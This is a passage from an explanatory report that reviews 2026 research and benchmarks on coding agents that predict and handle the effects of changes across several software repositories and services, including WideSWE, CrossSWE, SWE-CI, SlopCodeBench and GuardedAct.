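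Using commits as answer keys is an established practice. *Intelligent Software Tooling for Improving Software Development* (2023), a dissertation, built a benchmark in much the same way from bug fixes in 25 projects. Thousands of commits are freely available, which is a great advantage, but nearly all of them stay inside one codebase, where a compiler or a search for callers would find many of the effects anyway. WideSWE and CrossSWE span several repositories, but they test an agent's ability to make the edits rather than to predict their effects.

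### Following links between services with fixed rules

Developers at Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, once added a single line to a server program, putting a phone-number field in the customer record. The app's code still requested orders without a phone number, and the mismatch caused crashes that affected more than 20 million users.

Shi, Xie and colleagues, in *Datalog-Based Language-Agnostic Change Impact Analysis for Microservices*, presented a tool in 2025 that finds such connections without a language model. The tool, Microscope, translates source code and configuration files into facts in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One such rule might state that if Alice is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Charlie, then Alice is a grandparent of Charlie. Microscope's rules link pieces of code in the same way. For the Alipay change, the chain is:

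1. The new line declares a field in the customer record, so the customer record is affected.
2. The bill record contains a customer record, so it is affected too.
3. A function named "load" returns a bill record, so "load" is affected.
4. A configuration file makes "load" available to other programs.
5. The app calls "load", so the tool reports that call.

The researchers ran Microscope on 112 recent commits from ten Ant Group applications and four open-source ones. It flagged 338 of 11,458 service interfaces as affected, 59 of them wrongly, and missed 20, for a precision of 83% and a recall of 93%. When they removed its support for XML, the format of the configuration file in step 4, it missed 80 interfaces instead of 20. On average, testing only the flagged interfaces took 73% less time than testing all of the interfaces.

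These scores are far above katIA's, but the task is easier. Microscope reports every interface that a change could reach through the code, whether or not anything there will fail, while katIA has to predict what a developer will need to edit. Several of the researchers work for Ant Group, and the count of 20 includes only the misses that somebody noticed. Microscope also needs suitable rules for every framework a company uses. It would find invoicing in the shop if it could read both repositories, but it would find the nightly report only if someone had written rules for the copying job. *From Ripple to Boundary* (2026) proposes a similar mechanical calculation for a network of design diagrams and rule tables.

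If a language model can run a tool of this kind, a company has little reason to rely on the model's guess about dependencies that are explicit in the code.

### Learning from changes that were run

A dependency graph shows which components a change can reach, but not whether it will break them. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their answer key by running changes and recording which components broke, without using commits. They call these components the change's "blast set".

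The method has three stages. The first restores a system to a known state, applies one change that passes the edited repository's own tests, and records which other components fail. It then repeats this from the same state with a different change, so that any difference in damage comes from the change. The second stage trains a language model on these records, so that it learns to list what will break from a description of the change and the dependencies near it. In the third, an agent uses this knowledge before it releases a change.

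Most of the systems are artificial, with four to seven services that share a library, databases and message queues. The researchers hid part of each system from the dependency graph, including 60% of the links through which one service reads another's data. About 35% of the broken dependents could be reached only through a hidden link, like the nightly report in the shop.

On 90 changes to systems the trained model hadn't seen, its average F1 for the blast set was 0.571, compared with 0.431 for following the graph. Following the graph worked better for the links it contained. The model did better on hidden links, although its F1 there was only 0.304, compared with 0.189 for following the graph. It could predict some of these failures because the graph still held traces of the hidden links, such as the fact that one service depended in some way on another's repository.

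Su and colleagues also prove a version of the argument about the two shops with identical repositories, for a predictor given only the graph and the change. If a certain dependent breaks in three out of ten systems with the same graph and change, the best possible forecast is a 30% chance of breakage, and the average squared error can't fall below 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A forecast that a dependent has a 30% chance of breaking can still be useful. In the study's scoring, an agent loses 0.05 points for updating a dependent in advance and 0.25 for leaving it broken, so it should update any dependent whose chance of breaking exceeds 0.05/0.25, or 20%. A dependency graph can't support this decision because it shows only whether one system depends on another, not how likely a break is. An outage-risk score that gives one number for a whole change can't either, because it doesn't show which dependent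 to update.

The researchers compared a small coding model before and after the training to see whether the training improved its decisions. The model first listed the dependents it thought a change would affect, then chose which to update before the release. They did this with artificial systems and with real open-source libraries. For the libraries, they used the test suites of packages that depend on them to identify what had broken.

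| | Artificial, before | Artificial, after | Real libraries, before | Real libraries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected dependents found | 44% | 59% | 28% | 50% |
| Broken components per task | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Overall score | 0.721 | 0.773 | 0.453 | 0.613 |

The decisions did improve, and by more than they did after training on what an agent's own tools would return. That training raised the scores to at most 0.754 and 0.571. On the artificial systems, the whole gain came from preventing breaks. The drop in broken components added about 0.06 points, but the trained model also made slightly more updates, which reduced the net gain to 0.05. On the real libraries, most of the gain seems to have come from making fewer updates, which saves work rather than preventing outages. If the researchers used the same formula there, the drop in broken components accounts for only about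 0.02 of the 0.16-point gain.

The artificial systems are also a fairly easy test, because the researchers wrote the rules for what breaks, and the same generator produced the training and test systems. A simple statistical model that used only the type of change and the links around it had a higher F1 than the language model on the 90 changes. The language models were very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) or fewer, so a larger one might do better.

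In a separate comparison on artificial systems, plans based on the forecasts scored 0.757, and plans based on the graph scored 0.685. Checking every dependent before the release scored 0.826 with a penalty of 0.01 points per check, and 0.780 with a penalty of 0.02. When the penalty for checking is this small, a company does better to run every check than to predict the results. But it needs a list of the dependents to do that, and the orders team doesn't have one.

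## Tests that ask agents to change several repositories together

An agent that can't list a change's effects in advance might still handle them correctly once it can read the other systems' code. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this. Each gives a coding agent one or more repositories and a feature to add or a bug to fix, then runs tests on the resulting code. Unlike the impact-prediction scores, the results measure the agent's edits. On the two benchmarks where more than one repository has to change, the best agents completed 42.5% and 58.5% of the tasks.

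### WideSWE: every repository must pass

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 changes that developers made across two or three repositories. The researchers started with 1,729,171 pull requests from 103 families of related open-source projects, such as the repositories of the error-monitoring company Sentry. Of these, 109,233 linked to another repository in the same family. Grouping and filtering left 2,188 recent candidates, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They kept 635 that implemented a single feature or fix and needed substantial edits in several repositories, but they could get only 240 of these to run. In 192 of the 240, every repository that had to change had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. These 192 were 60 bug fixes and 132 features, and the final set has all the bug fixes and 60 of the features.

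In 96 of the tasks, one repository provides something that another uses. The other 24 require the same behaviour in parallel projects, such as Sentry's libraries for different programming languages, so they don't test downstream effects.

The agent receives a workspace and a description, which the researchers assembled from the original bug reports and pull requests. The workspace contains the target repositories, which have to change, and up to 20 related ones that don't. Nobody tells the agent which are which. To solve a task, it must make every target repository pass all its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, which the agent can't see.

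Agents could fail under such a strict rule because of harmless choices, so the researchers loosened the tests in 88 of the 120 tasks. One test, for example, required an error message to contain the words "generator must be", although the request specified only the type of error.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Bug fixes | Features | Repositories with all existing tests still passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
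| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 42.5% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Claude Code | 37.5% | 48.3% | 26.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 35.0% | 41.7% | 28.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code | 32.5% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 26.7% | 38.3% | 15.0% | 85.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 10.8% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 95.9% |

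OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, than in Anthropic's Claude Code. One task required edits to both the web framework Rails and Propshaft, a library that supplies files to it. In Codex CLI, the agent went back to the request after Propshaft's tests passed, then changed Rails too. In Claude Code, it changed only Propshaft.

The last column of the table shows how often the agents avoided regressions. With the best configuration, the existing tests detected no regressions in 91% of repositories. An agent can also score well here by doing very little. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the fewest tasks but had the best record on existing tests, because it often planned changes and never made them. The figures also describe single tasks, whereas regressions can accumulate over many successive changes, which the SWE-CI benchmark tracks.

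### How the best configuration failed

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI failed 69 of the 120 tasks. In 48 of these, at least one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by reading the agent's edits and run logs.

| Outcome | Share of the 69 failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't recognise a necessary change | 37.7% |
| It recognised the change but didn't make it | 2.9% |
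| It edited every target repository, but the tests failed | 59.4% |

One of the unrecognised changes was in a Sentry task that required the same policy in the company's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. The agent decided early that the target was the Go library. It later opened the Python code, but only as an example. The Go library passed all 14 of its fail-to-pass tests, and the Python and Ruby libraries passed none of theirs.

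The share of overlooked effects is probably higher than 37.7%, because the researchers classify any failure with edits in every target repository as a wrong edit. In another Sentry task, the agent changed the right two repositories but missed one place in the Python library, which kept overwriting data it should have preserved. An engineer would call that a missed effect, but the researchers classified it as a wrong edit.

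One failure involved Symbolicator, the service that Sentry uses to make crash reports readable. The task required other programs to send Symbolicator information about the error that caused a crash. The intended contract called for a structured record with the error's type and, optionally, the module it came from. The agent instead used a single piece of text with the error's name, both in Symbolicator and in the sending program. One of the agent's tests left the new field empty and another filled it with text. Neither used a structured record, and all 18 tests in the local suite passed. When the hidden tests sent a proper record, Symbolicator rejected it and passed only one of six fail-to-pass tests. The task's other two repositories passed all of theirs.

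This case should worry companies that rely on agents to write contract tests. The sender and receiver matched and the tests passed, but all three were based on the same misreading of the request. A similar problem arises when a second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. A test written by someone who knew the intended format would have exposed the error immediately.

The correct behavior can also differ between repositories. In one task the agent solved, which involved the communication system gRPC, the Java sender had to send only timeouts above zero, while the Go receiver had to keep accepting zero from older senders.

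### One run for all repositories or one run for each

An agent that overlooks a repository might do better if it worked on one at a time. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI on the 89 tasks whose descriptions they could use unchanged for a single repository. The agent worked on each target repository in a separate run, without access to the others, and a task counted as solved only if every run succeeded.

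| | One joint run | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 36 of 89 (40.4%) | 32 of 89 (36.0%) |
| Bug fixes solved | 10 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Features solved | 26 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| Target repositories that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Requests to the model per task | 95 | 297 |

Twelve tasks succeeded only in the joint run, and eight only in the separate runs. If a coin toss had decided each of these 20 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the overall difference is weak evidence that either setup works better. The opposite results for bug fixes and features are more interesting, but they also come from few tasks.

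The separate runs often fixed repositories that the joint run had failed to edit. Of 20 such repositories, 12 passed in a separate run, compared with 5 of 53 that the joint run had edited but still got wrong. However, the researchers started separate runs only for repositories that needed changes, which gave the agent a hint that a real team wouldn't have.

Splitting the work also kept the agent from seeing information it needed. One task in the Ansible project required a query on data defined in another repository. In the joint run, the agent read that definition and used the right table and the field "started_at". In the separate run, it couldn't open the other repository and guessed a different table and a field called "started". The same model failed when it couldn't read the relevant file, which illustrates the argument about the two identical repositories.

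### CrossSWE: changes that work only together

In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 171 tasks, excluding features whose changes in each repository would work without the others. For each candidate task, they took the developers' edits and tested every combination of old and new repository versions. *N* repositories have 2^*N* combinations, so a task with two repositories has four, and the benchmark's one task with five has 32. They kept a candidate only if the desired behaviour appeared when every repository had its new version, and in no other combination.

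One task involves oauth2-proxy, which checks whether a visitor is logged in, and Higress, a gateway that directs incoming traffic. When a login session is renewed, the visitor's browser should receive several cookies. The old versions of the programs merged these cookies into one header line, which made logins fail. After the fix, oauth2-proxy passes the cookies on as a list, and Higress sends each one separately.

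| oauth2-proxy | Higress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Fails, because the cookies are merged |
| New | Old | Fails, because Higress doesn't handle the list |
| Old | New | Fails, because the cookies arrive already merged |
| New | New | Works |

All the models ran in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the tasks, at an average cost of about 35 US cents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.3%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.0% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.9%. The best score is 16 points higher than the best on WideSWE, but the difference doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the tasks are different and CrossSWE's workspaces contain only the repositories that have to change.

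Chen, Shi and colleagues also sorted the failures by type of error. The most common type was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or a build that broke because the two sides no longer matched. It accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. No whole number of GPT-6.1 Sol's 71 failures comes to 44.2%, so the researchers may have classified only some of them. The high share of mismatches is not surprising, because the researchers had selected tasks in which neither half works alone.

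In a more informative experiment, Chen, Shi and colleagues split the 165 tasks with two repositories into 330 one-sided tasks, in which the agent still had both repositories but needed to edit only one. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% of these, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 61.8%. They conclude that joint development "poses additional challenges beyond accessing multiple repositories". But a joint task also involves more work than a one-sided one, which alone would lower the success rate.

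### Testing for a special weakness between systems

Simple arithmetic helps to separate these explanations. If an agent handles each of two repositories correctly with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, as in the example of the ten dependents, it completes both with probability *p*². If agents had a special weakness at the boundary between systems, beyond the difficulty of each side, they should complete fewer tasks than that. The expected values below were calculated from the published success rates, and neither research team reports them.

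| | Success on one repository or side | Expected success on the task if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSWE, two repositories, GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.1% | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| WideSWE, three repositories, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| CrossSWE, GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6% | 41.7% | 58.5% |
| CrossSWE, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.8% | 38.2% | 52.6% |

Observed success is above the expected value in every row. The agent completed 46 of WideSWE's 107 tasks with two repositories, compared with about 43 expected under independence, a difference that chance could easily produce. The row for three repositories provides very little evidence because it covers only 13 tasks.

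In CrossSWE the gap is large. GPT-6.1 Sol would have completed 64.6% of the joint tasks if success on one side always came with success on the other. Its actual score was about six points lower. That score includes six tasks with three or more repositories, but without them it would still be between 57.0% and 60.6%. Apparently, an agent that can do one half of a CrossSWE task can usually do the other half.

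The one-sided tasks may also be harder than half of a joint task. The desired behaviour appears only when both repositories have changed, so the other repository presumably already contained the developers' edit, and the agent had to fit its code to their design. In a joint task, the agent can choose a format and use it in both repositories.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could still hide a special weakness. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and an agent succeeds with 90% of the repositories in easy tasks and 36% of those in hard ones. Its average is 63%, as in WideSWE. If its results in the two repositories of each task are independent, it completes both in 81% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. The observed 43.0% is slightly lower, which would suggest a slight weakness.

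In WideSWE, the agent worked on each repository in a separate run and could not see the others, so a task's outcomes across repositories should be linked mainly by how hard the task was. If these outcomes were independent, the 60.7% success rate per repository would predict about 31 solved tasks out of 89, and the agent solved 32. Differences in difficulty therefore don't seem to have raised WideSWE's task scores by much, though 89 tasks are too few to be sure.

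Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that an agent that misunderstands a shared format can fail on each side separately, which would lower the success rate from which the calculation starts. A better test would compare changes of equal size, some inside one repository and some across two. Chen, Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-6.1 Sol scores 75.2% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in single repositories, but those tasks differ from CrossSWE's in many other ways. Mismatches are also common within a single repository. *RepoGenesis* (2026), which asked agents to write whole web service repositories from a description, attributes 50.2% of failures to inconsistencies between files.

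The extra work in a joint task is enough to explain the lower scores, so they are poor evidence that agents are especially weak at handling effects between systems. Either way, a failure rate of around 50% is a problem for a company that needs both repositories to be right.

### Adapting code after a dependency changes

Often someone else has already changed one side, and a team only has to adapt its own code. The invoicing team would be in this position if it learned that "amount" was now in cents. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 95 cases in which an open-source project moved to a new major version of one of ten popular libraries and some of its tests stopped working. For example, version 5 of JUnit, a Java testing tool, replaces the label `@Before` with `@BeforeEach`. In 57 cases, the developers' repair uses a name from the library's new version that appears nowhere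 in the project's old code. An agent must know that name from training or find it in the library's documentation.

The researchers' tool, also called DepRepair, prepares this information in three steps before it asks a language model for the repair:

1. It has the model condense the library's release notes into rules that pair each old name with its replacement.
2. It searches the project for places that use the old names.
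3. It determines the type of change, such as a renaming or a redesign, and adds instructions for that type.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DepRepair | 89.5% | 82.1% |
| Coding agent, no release notes | 87.4% | 81.1% |
| Single request, no release notes | 82.1% | 71.6% |
| Single request, full release notes | 74.7% | 61.1% |
| Coding agent, full release notes | 73.7% | 57.9% |

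The agents were Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Without release notes, DepRepair led them by only one or two cases out of 95. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the experiment didn't let them build the project or run its tests.

Including the full release notes lowered every method's score by 7 to 23 points. This is some evidence for John Callery-Coyne's warning that more material can make a model's input noisier. Giving an agent all of a company's logs and documents could have the same effect unless something selects the relevant parts first.

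Yang and colleagues blame most failures on models that wrongly decided no change was necessary and returned an empty edit, but their counts don't fit this well. They report that Codex without release notes returned 21 empty edits but failed only 12 cases, even though a project whose tests are broken can't pass without an edit.

Success also depended on the type of change. Every method whose results were broken down by type repaired all the cases in which code had only moved to a new location. When a library had been redesigned, as in version 3 of the web framework Vue, DepRepair repaired 65% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 70% with Opus 4.6.

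*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates on a similar task. The benchmark includes 178 upgrades involving 23 packages. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 44.4% of them, or 48.6% when its instructions encouraged web searches. The model is slightly older, but the difference in scoring probably matters more. BeyondSWE requires all the existing tests to keep passing, while DepRepair's score counts only the tests related to the upgrade. DepRepair's ten libraries are also unusually well documented, so a team upgrading an internal service documented only by a two-line announcement can expect a success rate closer to BeyondSWE's, or lower.

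BeyondSWE has another 200 tasks in which the agent edits one repository but needs information from a related one. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 46.2% of these, and 55.2% when encouraged to search. Eight other pairs of runs compared results with and without search tools on four types of task. With the tools, 20 of the 32 scores improved and ten got worse. In one failed run, the agent researched a newer version of the web framework Django than the project supported and wrote code that was incompatible with the older version.

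### Rewriting a missing service

In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026) removed one service at a time from working systems and asked an agent to write it again. They used three services from each of four systems, three agents with models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder), two types of prompt and two settings, for 144 generated services in total. One of the systems was the train-ticket application that Abdelfattah and Cerny had analysed.

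In the first setting, the rest of the system stayed in place, including the calls to the missing service. With a short prompt, GPT-5's new services passed an average of 76% of the tests, Claude's 74% and Qwen's 51%. In the second setting, the researchers also deleted every trace of the service from the other programs, so the agent had only the written requirements. The averages rose to 98%, 97% and 82%.

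The researchers used different tests in the two settings, so the results don't show that agents integrate services better when they know less about the system. In the first setting, they used the missing service's own unit tests, which depend on internal details. In the second, they used the tests of the services that call it, because working code would have failed the unit tests over those details. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a payment service with a class called "MoneyTransaction", but the unit tests required "Money", so the tests couldn't compile.

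The callers' tests don't depend on internal names, but they cover only the behaviour that the callers test. In the train-ticket application, the original code passed 81.5% of these tests, while the replacements from five of the six combinations of agent and prompt passed 97%. This gap suggests that the tests measure something other than how faithfully a replacement matches the original's behaviour.

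Comparisons within one setting are safer. In the first setting, a written summary of the missing service lowered GPT-5's average from 76% to 50%. For one notification service, the summary focused on the main functions and only briefly mentioned certain database converters. GPT-5 had included these converters when it explored the code by itself, but omitted them when given the summary, and 12 of 18 tests failed. Across both settings and all agents, though, the difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant.

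Adnan and colleagues also included two private student projects that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. With the short prompt in the first setting, GPT-5 passed all the tests for the public train-ticket services, but 67% and 43% of those for the private projects. The projects differ in other ways too, but a company with private code should probably expect lower pass rates than those on public benchmarks.

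### Differences from a company's systems

WideSWE, CrossSWE, BeyondSWE and DepRepair all use public open-source code, which the models may have seen in training. Their tasks also come from unusually well-tested projects. WideSWE discarded more than two thirds of the suitable changes because the code wouldn't run or a repository lacked a test for the new behaviour. Many company systems would be excluded for the same reasons. On the other hand, the best agents available today may well score higher than the published results, because some of the strongest current models are missing from both WideSWE and CrossSWE, and CrossSWE stopped each run after 300 steps or 10 dollars.

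The benchmarks make it fairly easy to find the affected systems. CrossSWE gives the agent exactly the repositories that have to change, and its descriptions state what each task requires across them. WideSWE adds repositories that don't need edits, but always includes all the ones that do. In an equivalent test for the invented shop, the agent would be told to switch every program to cents and given all the programs' repositories, including the one with the copying job, which the orders team doesn't know about.

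None of the hidden tests use live traffic or years of stored data, so an agent could correctly convert the shop's code to cents and pass every test while leaving the old rows in euros.

Both benchmarks also score the agent's work only after all its edits are in place. Companies usually release services one at a time, so old and new versions run side by side for minutes or days. CrossSWE tested such mixtures, but with the developers' edits and only to select tasks. It didn't check whether an agent's edits keep existing behaviour intact when only some of them have been released. For the cookie repair, an agent would get full marks even if its new oauth2-proxy caused further login failures until the new Higress was running.

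## Tests over long maintenance periods and on running services

A service maintained by agents goes through hundreds of changes, each building on the code left by earlier ones, so even a small risk per change accumulates. In WideSWE, the best configuration kept all existing tests passing in 91% of repositories. If an agent did as well on each of ten successive changes to one service, and the outcomes were independent, it would complete all ten without a regression only 39% of the time.

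### SWE-CI: months of development in up to 20 rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions over many rounds of work. Each of its 100 tasks consists of two versions of an open-source Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents receive the older version and have to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, a program runs the tests, an "architect" agent studies the failures and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them. The next round starts from the edited code.

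The benchmark's main score, EvoScore, measures progress after every round. Suppose the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one 100, and an agent's code passes 90, 85 and 95 tests after three rounds. It has then closed 50%, 25% and 75% of the gap. (If the code passed fewer than 80, progress would be negative.) With *a*ᵢ for the progress after round *i*,

EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* *a*ᵢ / Σ γ^*i*.

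If γ is 1, the score is the plain average, 0.50. If γ is 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, and the score is 0.57.

A net count can hide regressions, because the rise from 80 to 90 passing tests might mean that ten were repaired, or that 15 were repaired and five broken. The researchers therefore report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test began to fail. Most of the 20 models stayed below 25%, and only two versions of Claude Opus exceeded 50%. State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark*, an unofficial summary that counts 18 models, gives 76% for Opus 4.6 and 51% for Opus 4.5. Most models completed fewer than half of the tasks.

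These rates make the agents look more destructive than they would be in ordinary use. A regression counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round, and the programmer agent wasn't allowed to run tests. A normal coding agent would have seen many of the failures and corrected them before opening a pull request. The rates also depend on the number of rounds. Over ten independent rounds, a zero-regression rate of 25% corresponds to a regression in about 13% of rounds, and a rate of 76% corresponds to a regression in about 3% of rounds.

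The results are also becoming outdated, because the published scores stop in the spring and newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. The models released in 2026 improved the most. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks.

SWE-CI is less informative about whether an agent's earlier edits cause errors in its later ones. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if each model's trend were decided by a coin toss, at least 12 would show an increase about a quarter of the time. Chen, Xu and colleagues also point out that later rounds contain harder work because the agents deal with the easy requirements first.

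### An early choice that makes later changes harder

Suppose an agent adapts the invented shop's three dependent programs to cents by writing "divide by 100" separately in each. All the tests pass. A year later, the shop begins to sell in Japan. The yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, so dividing by 100 is wrong for yen prices. Someone now has to find and edit all three copies, whereas a shared function would have needed only one edit. An agent that finds each copy with probability 0.95 finds all three 86% of the time. No test could have revealed the problem when the first change was made, because the copies and a shared function give identical results for euros.

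Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark *SlopCodeBench* around such choices. They argue that a project written by people, like those in SWE-CI, has already settled many design decisions, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own. In their benchmark, agents start from scratch. One of the 36 problems asks for a program that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through the program can pass the first set of tests, but then has to keep rewriting the program as languages are added. Each request goes to a fresh run that sees the existing code but not the earlier conversation or any of the tests.

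The 36 problems contain 196 requests. No model completed every request of even one problem.

| Model | Passed all tests, old and new | Passed all tests for the new request | Passed the core tests for the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

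The core tests cover only what the request explicitly states or shows. GPT 5.5 passed every new test on 55 requests, but on 26 of these its code failed a test from an earlier request. Some of those failures may be old mistakes it never fixed rather than regressions. When code must also pass all earlier tests, one early mistake can make every later request count as a failure. *EvoWeb* (2026), a newer benchmark for web applications, instead scores agents over a range of users, from one who gives up after a poor result to one who tolerates any failure.

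Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. They calculated a "mass" for each function by multiplying its complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it, by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above ten. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the ten small ones have a combined mass of 200, so the program's erosion is 50%.

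Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and on average the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the later deterioration. The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first request to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per request more than doubled.

Bad early choices may have made later work harder, but the later requests may also have been more difficult. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the later requests to agents that start from clean code. Until someone has separated them, a company has better grounds to expect its agents' code to become more tangled than to predict how many failures this will cause.

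*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on large changes. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent must implement a whole software release, editing 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% of the single-issue tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that solved each issue independently with probability 0.728 would complete four issues 28% of the time and five issues 20% of the time, so the drop could occur even if agents had no particular weakness with large changes. The tasks that no agent solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two.

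The scaffold made an even larger difference for one model. GLM-4.7 solved 4.2% of the tasks in OpenHands and 39.6% in SWE-agent, well above the 25% that the researchers present as the best result. The 39.6% figure needs checking, because they also report that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold. No single combination could then have solved more than about 36%, unless this count excludes the GLM runs.

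### From a symptom back to its cause

All these benchmarks test code in a repository. When a fault appears in a running system, an engineer traces it from the symptom back to its cause. In the shop, someone notices that the nightly report shows sales at a hundred times their usual value. The report reads a table that a scheduled job fills from the orders database, and the orders team released a new version yesterday. Forecasting the effect of that release means following the same links in the opposite direction. An agent that doesn't know about the scheduled job can fail at either task.

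Diagnosis is still easier than forecasting in one important respect, because the effect has already happened. An agent making a forecast has to consider every program that might use "amount" and every way each might fail, without any sign of which ones matter. Someone investigating the report has one wrong number, knows roughly when it first appeared, and can check a suspicion by reverting orders to its old version in a test system. Claude had the same advantage when it searched for the debugging flag at Anthropic.

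Links between programs are also easier to trace from a symptom back to its cause than from a change forward to its effects. The report's code names the table it reads, but the orders code contains no reference to the report. An agent can therefore be good at diagnosis and still poor at forecasting, so success on live incidents is weak evidence that it can approve releases. Diagnosis also depends on somebody noticing the symptom, and it is harder when there are several releases on the same day or the alarm is in a program far from the fault.

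### GuardedAct: testing a repair before running it

After an agent diagnoses a failure, it has to choose a repair, which also has downstream effects. For example, restarting an overloaded service may cut off every program waiting for it. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) built GuardedAct, a system that estimates these effects first.

GuardedAct receives a diagnosis, a dependency graph and recent measurements. A language model then proposes actions from a fixed list of five: restart a service, drain it (move its work elsewhere), shift traffic, limit the rate of requests or roll back a configuration. The system tries each action in a simulated copy, in which simple stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of measurements. The simulator spreads the effects along the dependency graph for 60 simulated seconds. The blast radius of an action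 *a* is

B(*a*) = Σ w(*s*) × p(*s*|*a*),

where the sum covers the services within three links of the target. The weight w(*s*) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated probability of harm, p(*s*|*a*), is the fraction of the simulated time during which the service is degraded, meaning that its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points.

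Suppose that restarting the orders service degrades the shop's website, with a weight of 0.8, for 30 of the 60 seconds, and invoicing, with a weight of 0.4, for 15 seconds. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.50. GuardedAct combines this with a reversibility score *r* for the type of action, which the researchers derived from 30 recovery records that they had labelled by hand:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − *r*).

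B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. If the confidence is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically. Otherwise, a person has to review it.

| Invented action | Blast radius | Reversibility | Rollback confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart orders | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Person reviews it |
| Limit requests to orders | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.78 | Runs automatically |
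| Roll back a setting | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Runs automatically |

Under this formula, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so at this threshold it always runs, however much damage the simulation predicts. Yet if a setting had controlled whether the shop stored prices in euros or cents, rolling it back would leave prices in both units. The formula also compares actions only with each other, so the decisions would be the same if every blast radius were 100 times larger.

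The definition of harm matters even more, because it covers only programs that become slower or return errors. An action that made invoicing wrongly charge 4,990 euros for a lamp would therefore have a blast radius of zero. The calculation also assumes that the dependency graph is complete, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers tested GuardedAct on a public demonstration system, a small social network with 30 running service instances. They injected five faults 100 times each, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and an invalid setting.

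| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Language model limited to the five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

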